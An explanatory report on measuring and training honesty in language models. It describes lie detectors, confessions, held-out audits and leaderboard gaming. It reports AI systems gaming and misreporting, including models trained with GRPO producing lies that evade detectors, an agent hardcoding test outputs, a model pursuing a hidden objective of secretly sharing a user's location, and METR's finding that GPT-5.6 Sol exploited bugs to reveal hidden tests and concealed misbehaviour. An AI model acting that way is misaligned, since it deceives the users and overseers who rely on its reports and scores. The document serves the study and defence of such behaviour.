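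The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to judge factual claims, then trained probes to predict its verdicts from the activations of Gemma 3 12B. One probe flagged claims that were probably false, and the model had to maintain, retract or correct each one. Other probes, reading a frozen copy of the model, helped score the retractions and corrections. Computing these rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini as the judge.

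The full system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model itself making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from retractions and corrections inserted while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the errors that these insertions resolved. Using the trained model without the probes would therefore give only the 10-point reduction.

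Prasad and colleagues found no sign that the model had learned to evade the probes. The model still made about 63 factual claims per answer, so it had not lowered its error count by saying less. The probes also selected equally good corrections whether run on the frozen copy or the trained model. However, Gemini supplied the probes' training labels and judged the final results, so any consistent error by Gemini would not show up. Training lasted only 360 steps, and the researchers acknowledge that more optimisation might lead to evasion.

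A frozen copy can't be enough protection. Cundy and Gleave also ran their detector on the original model's activations, and GRPO training still produced lies that the detector missed. The incentives probably explain much of the difference between their result and Goodfire's. Cundy and Gleave rewarded an undetected lie twice as much as the truth, whereas nothing in the Goodfire experiment rewarded the model for being wrong. A detector seems safer in training when the rest of the reward doesn't favour lying, but a reward based on human approval often does.

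### Confessions with a separate reward

The model's own report is another source of evidence. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025) describes "confessions", a method that Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in December 2025. After GPT-5 Thinking has answered a user, a system message prompts it to write a structured report. The report lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, analyses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties and difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the report on completeness and accuracy, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer.

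Suppose an agent cheats on a programming task by writing the expected outputs into its code, and earns 1 point because the tests pass. If a grader took the point away when the agent admitted cheating, honesty would have to earn more than 1 point to be worthwhile. With separate rewards for the task and the report, the agent keeps the point whatever it reports, so an accurate report can only add to its total. Four of the OpenAI researchers compare the confession to an "anonymous tip line" that lets the model turn itself in and still keep its reward (quoted in Willison, 2026).

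For the same reason, confessions don't discourage cheating. They also become less reliable if the developer uses them to decide which answers to reinforce. If OpenAI discarded every answer whose confession admitted a fault, the only cheating answers left in training would be those whose confessions didn't admit the cheating, and training would make such confessions more common. OpenAI can safely use confessions to find and repair a weak grader, because this doesn't penalise the answers that exposed it.

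In OpenAI's tests, which were designed to provoke hallucination, disobedience, scheming and cheating, the model broke the rules and failed to confess in about 4.4 per cent of runs on average. That would mean it confessed to 91 per cent of its violations if it broke the rules in half of all runs, but only 78 per cent if it broke them in a fifth. In some of the cheating tests, the model confessed to nearly 90 per cent of its violations.

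In another experiment, a weak model graded both the answers and the confessions. The trained model learned to exploit the weak grader, so its answers scored higher while becoming less accurate. Although it could have exploited the confession grader in the same way, its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every violation. Describing what it had done was apparently an easier way to earn the reward than inventing a convincing false account.

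### How much of the gain is honesty

GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly reliably before OpenAI trained it to, and the training improved its confessions only modestly. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic whose group has tested similar methods, doubts that the improvement came from greater honesty. OpenAI's tests gave the model reasons to misbehave, but it isn't clear that they gave it any reason to lie about it afterwards. When OpenAI's researchers examined missed confessions from before and after training, they found confusion and ambiguous instructions but no deliberate omissions. So there was little lying to correct, and the training may mostly have made the reports more thorough.

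OpenAI's researchers argue that the model had not simply learned to please the grader used in training, because the tests used a different prompt, which asked whether the report mentioned the specific fault. They accept that thoroughness may explain much of the gain, but think honesty may have improved too. OpenAI did not run the weak-grader experiment without confession training for comparison, so it is unclear whether the training made the confessions more accurate or they would have improved anyway.

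*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) tested self-reports in a setting where the model did lie. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions, each used once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. In both versions, the model replied honestly when the user asked whether its answer was true. The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective, such as secretly sharing a user's location, and told it to keep the objective confidential.

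The untrained model never admitted to having a hidden objective. After training, it almost always admitted to one when it had one, and its admissions were almost always true. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. Follow-up questions recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the objective's details, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, that share didn't fall when the researchers gave the model a harmless cover story.

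The trained model still pursued its hidden objectives as successfully as before, so it had become more honest about its behaviour without behaving better. The method also teaches the model to give wrong answers so that it has something to admit, which a developer would not want in a product. But the wrong answers may be essential, because training on the honest replies alone reportedly had almost no effect. The original model already admitted simple factual errors when asked, so those replies taught it nothing new.

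Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, avoided this problem by training Claude models to give honest answers to prompts that encourage deception. They tested the models in five settings unrelated to the training data, including one where a Claude model had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, and another drawn from MASK. Average honesty rose from 27 to 52 per cent, and to 65 per cent when the researchers also asked for honesty in the prompt. Training on ordinary code or text had less effect, so the models were not just forgetting how to lie.

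Wang and colleagues also trained an "honest-only" mode, hoping that the model would tell the truth there even if it lied elsewhere. This did not clearly work better than general honesty training. The models still sometimes lied in that mode, and training them to be honest there also made their ordinary answers more honest. So a developer can't assume that rewarding confessions separately will make their honesty independent of the rest of training. If the main reward teaches the model to deceive, some of that deception may carry over to its confessions.

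*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the model writes its main answer. Training the reporter therefore can't affect ordinary answers, whereas confession training changes the weights that also produce them. But later training of the main model could still change what the reporter can learn from it.

### Whether the test models were lying

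Results like these are hard to interpret if the false statements in the tests were not lies. A model trained to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still treats the sky as blue. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or be repeating it by reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that many models trained to lie for research fail this requirement. In a post about the paper, they report examining seven families of such models and finding, for most, only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. The models' creators had usually checked only that the models made the false statements.

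Detectors may look worse than they are, because no detector can find a lie in a sincere mistake. They may also look better than they are if they have learned to recognise the effects of the special training. Cooney and colleagues built 13 reasoning models whose written reasoning confirms the hidden belief.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) looked for falsehoods that researchers had not planted. Qwen3, a family of Chinese models trained to censor politically sensitive topics, often makes false statements about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong. It occasionally answers the same questions correctly, which suggests that it has the information and suppresses it. Censorship is only one reason a model might lie, but these models are more like the ones a developer would have to check than models with planted falsehoods are.

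Detectors also do much worse on unfamiliar lies. Cundy and Gleave trained their detector on thousands of examples from the same dataset they tested it on, and it scored a lie above a truthful answer 99 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues allowed no examples from their test settings, because a developer has none for the lies that matter most. When they asked the model whether its own statement was true, its answers ranked lies above truths 82 per cent of the time. The best method they tried reached 88 per cent, and probes on activations did worse than asking. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90 per cent with few false alarms, but detectors probably cannot achieve that for many kinds of lie.

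### Train on the signal, select with it, or keep it for audit

A developer can put a signal of dishonesty in the training reward, use it to choose between finished models, or reserve it for audits that affect neither training nor model selection.

| Use | Effect on the model | What a good score shows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Changes its behaviour directly | Very little, since the model may have learned to pass |
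| Choosing between models | None on any single model, but favours those the signal misjudges | Something, but less after each round of choosing |
| Audit only | None | As much as the signal ever could |

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* uses a scenario to show the value of selection. Suppose 90 per cent of attempts to train an honest model fail, and a test correctly classifies 90 per cent of both honest and dishonest models. Of 100 attempts, 10 produce an honest model, and 9 of those pass. Nine of the 90 dishonest models also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being honest, compared with 10 per cent before the test. The developer needs five or six attempts on average to get a pass.

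Suppose the developer has a second test that is just as good and makes its errors independently. A model that passes both has a 90 per cent chance of being honest, but getting one takes about 11 attempts, which few developers could afford for a large model. The developer could instead train on the first test and use the second only to check the result. If half of the models trained this way are honest, one that passes the second test also has a 90 per cent chance of being honest, and getting it takes about two attempts. If only a fifth are honest, the chance falls to 69 per cent. Training is the better choice if it makes at least half of the models honest. It gives a less reliable result if most models learn to pass the first test without being honest, and the results with GRPO show that this can happen.

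The comparison assumes that training on the first test doesn't make the second less reliable. If both rely on similar evidence, a model that has learned to pass one will probably pass the other, even if it still lies. A developer can check this by training a small model known to lie against one test and measuring how well the others catch its remaining lies.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post on selection, argues that training signals and tests are not naturally separate. Almost any training objective already contains measures that correlate somewhat with good behaviour, so developers have to choose which ones to hold back. The measures they hold back determine how well they can measure the result.

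Demonstrations of honest answers, like those Wang and colleagues used, seem the safest of these signals to train on because the model imitates the answers and gets no reward for evading a detector. Rewarding confessions separately is riskier because a model can still mislead the grader, though the evidence so far is encouraging. Detectors that read activations are the best candidates to hold back from training, since they don't depend on what the model reports. The written reasoning before an answer is also worth holding back, because penalising suspicious reasoning can teach a model to omit that reasoning while continuing the behaviour.

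A developer who trains on their only reliable signal has no way to find out whether the training worked. A developer who trains on a detector anyway should measure the detector's performance again on the trained model's answers, by having experts read a random sample of those it did not flag. If the experts find no lies in 300 answers, the rate of lies among unflagged answers is probably below 1 per cent. If they find 30, about a tenth of unflagged answers are lies, and the developer should go back to the model from before that training.

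## Detect gaming and report the results

Re-checking a lie detector against fresh expert labels is one example of a check that can be used for any honesty metric. The developer compares the target score, which training optimises, with held-out metrics not used in training or model selection. The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose the held-out metrics before training starts, and pick ones that rely on different evidence from the target. If the target is an automatic claim checker, these could be expert labels or a pressure test such as MASK.
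2. Save a checkpoint, a copy of the model, at regular intervals. Plot the target and held-out scores of every checkpoint on one chart.
3. Stop when a held-out score levels off or falls while the target score keeps rising.
4. Have experts label a random sample of answers from the checkpoints around that point, without knowing which checkpoint wrote an answer or how the target metric scored it.
5. Replace the private test questions regularly.
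6. Test the chosen model under conditions that resemble use, with real prompts, the product's usual tools and no scoring rule in the question, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

Questions need replacing because they leak. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the logs of AI agents and found that some searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, instead of solving the task. Outside evaluators who test a model over the internet also send every question to the developer's servers. To keep the questions private, they must either get the developer to agree not to store them or run the model on their own machines.

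Using a held-out score to decide when to stop is a mild form of model selection, so the developer needs one more set of questions that nobody opens until the model is final.

### Five checkpoints

Suppose a developer trains a model to write answers that an automatic claim checker accepts. Experts judge each checkpoint's answers to the same 500 questions, and a held-out quiz with an answer key provides a cheaper check.

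| Checkpoint | Target: claim checker accepts | Right on the quiz | Right according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 60% | 61% |
| 2 | 70% | 66% | 66% |
| 3 | 76% | 69% | 70% |
| 4 | 81% | 69% | 68% |
| 5 | 85% | 66% | 65% |

A developer who saw only the target would release checkpoint 5, which is less accurate than checkpoint 2. The gap between the target and the experts' figure had grown from 1 point to 6 by checkpoint 3, but accuracy was still improving. A widening gap is therefore not enough reason to stop.

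The peak is hard to recognise when it happens. Suppose 30 answers went from right to wrong between checkpoints 3 and 4, and 20 went from wrong to right. The net loss is 2 points with a standard error of 1.4, which could be chance. Now suppose that by checkpoint 5, 50 answers had got worse since checkpoint 3 and 25 had got better. That loss is 5 points with a standard error of 1.7, which is unlikely to be chance. So the developer has to train somewhat past the peak to identify it, and then go back to checkpoint 3.

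Part of Checkpoint 3's lead on those 500 questions may be luck, so the developer should publish the checkpoint's accuracy on the unopened set.

### How large the audit sample must be

If experts label different questions for each checkpoint, the number needed per checkpoint is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies before and after the fall. The constant gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall and a 5 per cent chance of reporting a change when there is none. Detecting a fall from 70 to 65 per cent takes about 1,370 answers from each checkpoint. A fall from 95 to 90 per cent takes about 430, because accuracy varies less from sample to sample near 100 per cent.

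Giving both checkpoints the same questions greatly reduces the number of labelled answers needed. The number of questions is then about 7.84 × d / (p₁ − p₂)², where d is the share of questions on which the verdict changes in either direction. If 15 per cent of verdicts change, detecting a five-point fall takes about 470 questions, or 940 labelled answers instead of 2,740. If 25 per cent change, it takes about 780 questions. Detecting a two-point fall would take nearly 2,000 questions even if only 10 per cent of verdicts changed.

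If the experts mislabel a random 10 per cent of answers, a five-point fall looks like four points, and the audit needs at least 50 per cent more questions to detect it. Frequent checks cause false alarms. With ten independent comparisons at the 5 per cent significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 per cent, so a developer should confirm a fall on fresh questions before abandoning a training run.

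Labelling 500 answers from each of five checkpoints would cost $10,000, using the earlier estimate of $4 an answer for checking claims by hand. Most developers who train large models can afford this.

### Signs of gaming in honesty scores

Some kinds of gaming show up in ordinary statistics before experts label anything new. The table describes a hypothetical model before and after training on an honesty metric. Easy questions are those the model got right in at least nine of ten attempts before training.

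| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 20% | 60% |
| Right, among answers with a disclaimer | 40% | 70% |
| Right, among answers without one | 80% | 74% |
| Refusals on easy questions | 2% | 12% |
| Refusals on hard questions | 30% | 33% |
| Supported claims per answer | 16 | 9 |
| Unsupported claims per answer | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong answers, scoring rule shown | 25% | 10% |
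| Wrong answers, scoring rule hidden | 25% | 24% |

The model now adds disclaimers three times as often, but they are a much weaker sign that an answer is wrong. Answers with a disclaimer used to be half as likely to be right as those without one, and now they are only four percentage points less likely. Average calibration can improve without making disclaimers more informative. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that recent frontier models' stated confidence matches their average accuracy noticeably better. They have become better at distinguishing the tasks they will solve from those they won't on some benchmarks, but not on others.

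If a model declines because it is uncertain, most of its refusals should be on hard questions. Here nearly all the new refusals are on easy ones, which suggests that the model declines for reasons unrelated to its ability to answer them. Training with a faulty checker that rejects correct answers can cause the same behavior, so the developer should inspect the checker too.

The share of supported claims rose from 80 to 90 per cent, but each answer now contains seven fewer supported claims. The shorter answers are better if the missing claims were padding. Experts can check this by listing what a good answer to each question must include.

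The last two rows are the clearest evidence of gaming. The model became careful only when the question included the scoring rule, which users' questions rarely do.

A sudden absence of bad behaviour also deserves suspicion. In its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. This somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

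### How votes become ratings

Public rankings are harder to protect from gaming because many developers compete for the same score. The best known, Arena, started at UC Berkeley in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena before taking its current name. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one.

LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, converts votes into ratings by fitting the Bradley–Terry model with a logistic regression. Developers do much the same when they train a reward model, but LMSYS rates whole models instead of single answers. The scale matches the Elo scale used for debaters, so a lead of 100 points again means winning about 64 per cent of contests. If A is rated above B and B above C, the formula also predicts how often A would beat C, even if no visitor has compared them.

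Voters may reward length and formatting as well as content, so LMSYS introduced "style control", which adds the style differences between the two answers to the regression. If voters picked the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time, a model that always wrote the longer answer would gain about 70 points over an equally good rival. With style control, the regression attributes those points to length rather than to the model.

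### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Comparing ratings is fair only if every model's rating comes from an unbiased sample of votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million Chatbot Arena contests among 243 models and concluded that the site gave large companies two advantages. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete there.

One advantage was private testing, which let a company try several variants of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 anonymous variants shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. To show that this inflates ratings, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between.

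LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error of these two scores overlap. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result even when the models are the same. The published margins imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical entries would score roughly 20 points too high on average. LMArena estimates the inflation at 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and points out that it disappears as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues' simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants deserves little weight, because it depends on how much they assumed the variants differed.

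Fresh votes don't remove real differences between variants. Two versions of another Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. LMArena says testing has the benefit of helping companies find their best models, but the "best" variant is the one voters like most, so choosing the best of 27 means selecting for approval. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such rankings measure "the persuasiveness of outputs to typical users". Singh and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish this, because they studied unequal testing rather than whether the winning answers were true.

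The other advantage was data. The researchers estimate that OpenAI and Google received 20.4 and 19.2 per cent of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7 per cent. To measure the effect of this data, they trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of it. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site, the version with no arena data beat a Llama model in 23.5 per cent of contests, and the version with 70 per cent arena data won 49.9 per cent. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent.

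LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so the experiment doesn't measure gains with human voters. It also says that any company may test as many variants as its capacity allows, under a policy that has been public since March 2024. The objection to ArenaHard is fair, but the result still resembles the five-checkpoint example because the target score doubled while a held-out score stayed flat. Even live users' prompts repeat to some extent, and 7.3 per cent of those Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

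### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the site. Visitors had voted on an experimental chat version, different from the model Meta released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental".

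The released version ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, which relied on a social media post for the figure. The Decoder reported that style control moved the experimental version only from second to fifth. If both reports are right, length and formatting probably account for a small part of the difference. Style control can't correct for qualities left out of the regression, such as a flattering tone.

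### What Arena has changed

Since September 2025 Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version. It also filters out repeated prompts and voters with anomalous patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In May 2026 it found that voters in battles that start inside ordinary chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies, and it added both effects to the regression. It now publishes the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold.

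Singh and colleagues' main demand was that LMArena permanently publish every private score. Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena still reports those scores only to the company concerned and lets companies test several variants (LMArena, 2025). The "preliminary" label addresses scores inflated by luck, but not companies' selection of the variants that win the most approval.

Arena now publishes measures that rely less on votes. One ranking combines votes with checks on more than 2 million factual claims, and gives factuality a default weight of 25 per cent. Arena says that models which aren't factual can hardly reach the top, but if the weights apply directly to rating points, a 30-point lead in votes offsets a 90-point deficit in factuality. In October 2026 the company added an Alignment Index, which uses real agent sessions to count failures such as unauthorised actions and presenting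 unfinished work as complete.

Arena has also had to repair its "steerability" score for agents, which originally measured how often an agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. An agent that made 20 mistakes and fixed 18 would score 90 per cent, while one that made only 2 and fixed 1 would score 50. In September 2026 Arena began scoring every turn of the conversation, so that getting things right the first time counts.

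### Three time horizons for one model

Changing the scoring rules can alter a result far more than any of these corrections. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In some attempts, the model exploited bugs to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

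| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval in the middle row extends to more than five years of full-time work. The estimate of over 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

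Counting cheating as failure estimates what the model achieves within the rules, while counting it as success assumes the model could have solved those tasks honestly. An evaluator should choose in advance how the main score will count cheating, and publish the scores from the alternative methods beside it. METR adds that instructions and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a report should include both.

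### Who should hold the metric

A developer knows its model best and can test every checkpoint cheaply, so it should run the training reward and the held-out scores used to decide when to stop. But it loses money when it delays a release, which gives it a reason to prefer whichever measure is improving, so it shouldn't be the only judge of the final model.

Outside evaluators have less reason than developers to want a good result, but they depend on developers for access and often for income. LMArena sells evaluations to AI companies and says it works with OpenAI, Google and xAI. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos announced in June 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $100 million. This income gives LMArena a reason to keep its largest customers satisfied. It need not bias the rankings, which would lose their value if people stopped trusting them.

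When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version, the models' raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

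A regulator can require access and publication even if a developer is unwilling. But rules change slowly, and Germany's removal deadlines show how easily lawmakers can settle on a figure that is simple to count. A legal minimum honesty score would also give every developer the same target. Regulators would do better to require developers to publish error counts and scoring choices, as the Digital Services Act does for the accuracy of automated moderation.

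The outside evaluator should hold the unseen test questions and the expert labels, much as Google's raters test its search rankings without setting them. The evaluator's contract should let it publish a bad result, and the developer should not be able to choose which of several evaluations becomes public.

### A reporting template

The example entries describe checkpoint 3 from the worked example, after an outside evaluator tested it on 1,000 unopened questions. All the figures are invented.

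| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test conditions | Source of the questions, tools, and whether the prompt stated the scoring rule | Users' questions, no tools, rule not stated |
| Accuracy | Right answers as a share of all questions, with a margin of error | 69% ± 3 |
| Error rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions, and of questions answered | 19% ± 2 of all, 22% of those answered |
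| Abstention | Share declined, overall and on easy questions, and share right when told to guess | 12% overall, 3% on easy questions, 20% right when guessing |
| Score with error penalties | Points per 100 questions at two or more penalties | 50 at L = 1, 12 at L = 3 |
| Calibration | Brier score, and accuracy at each level of stated confidence | 0.14; 87% right when stating 90% or more |
| Honesty under pressure | Shares of honest replies, lies, and evasions or missing beliefs; right answers abandoned under pushback, minus a control | 48%, 22% and 30%; 9 points |
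| Scoring choices | Treatment of partial answers and cheating, with results under the alternatives | Partial answers count as wrong; accuracy is 71% if they count as right |
| Trained on | Every score in the reward, and every score that influenced the choice of model | Claim checker in the reward; quiz and 500 expert-labelled questions for choosing among five checkpoints |
| Held out | Measures with no influence on the model, and how often anyone has used them | 1,000 questions, opened once; pressure and pushback tests, run once |
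| Independence | Who ran the tests, who paid, and who could block publication | Outside evaluator, paid by the developer; nobody could block publication |
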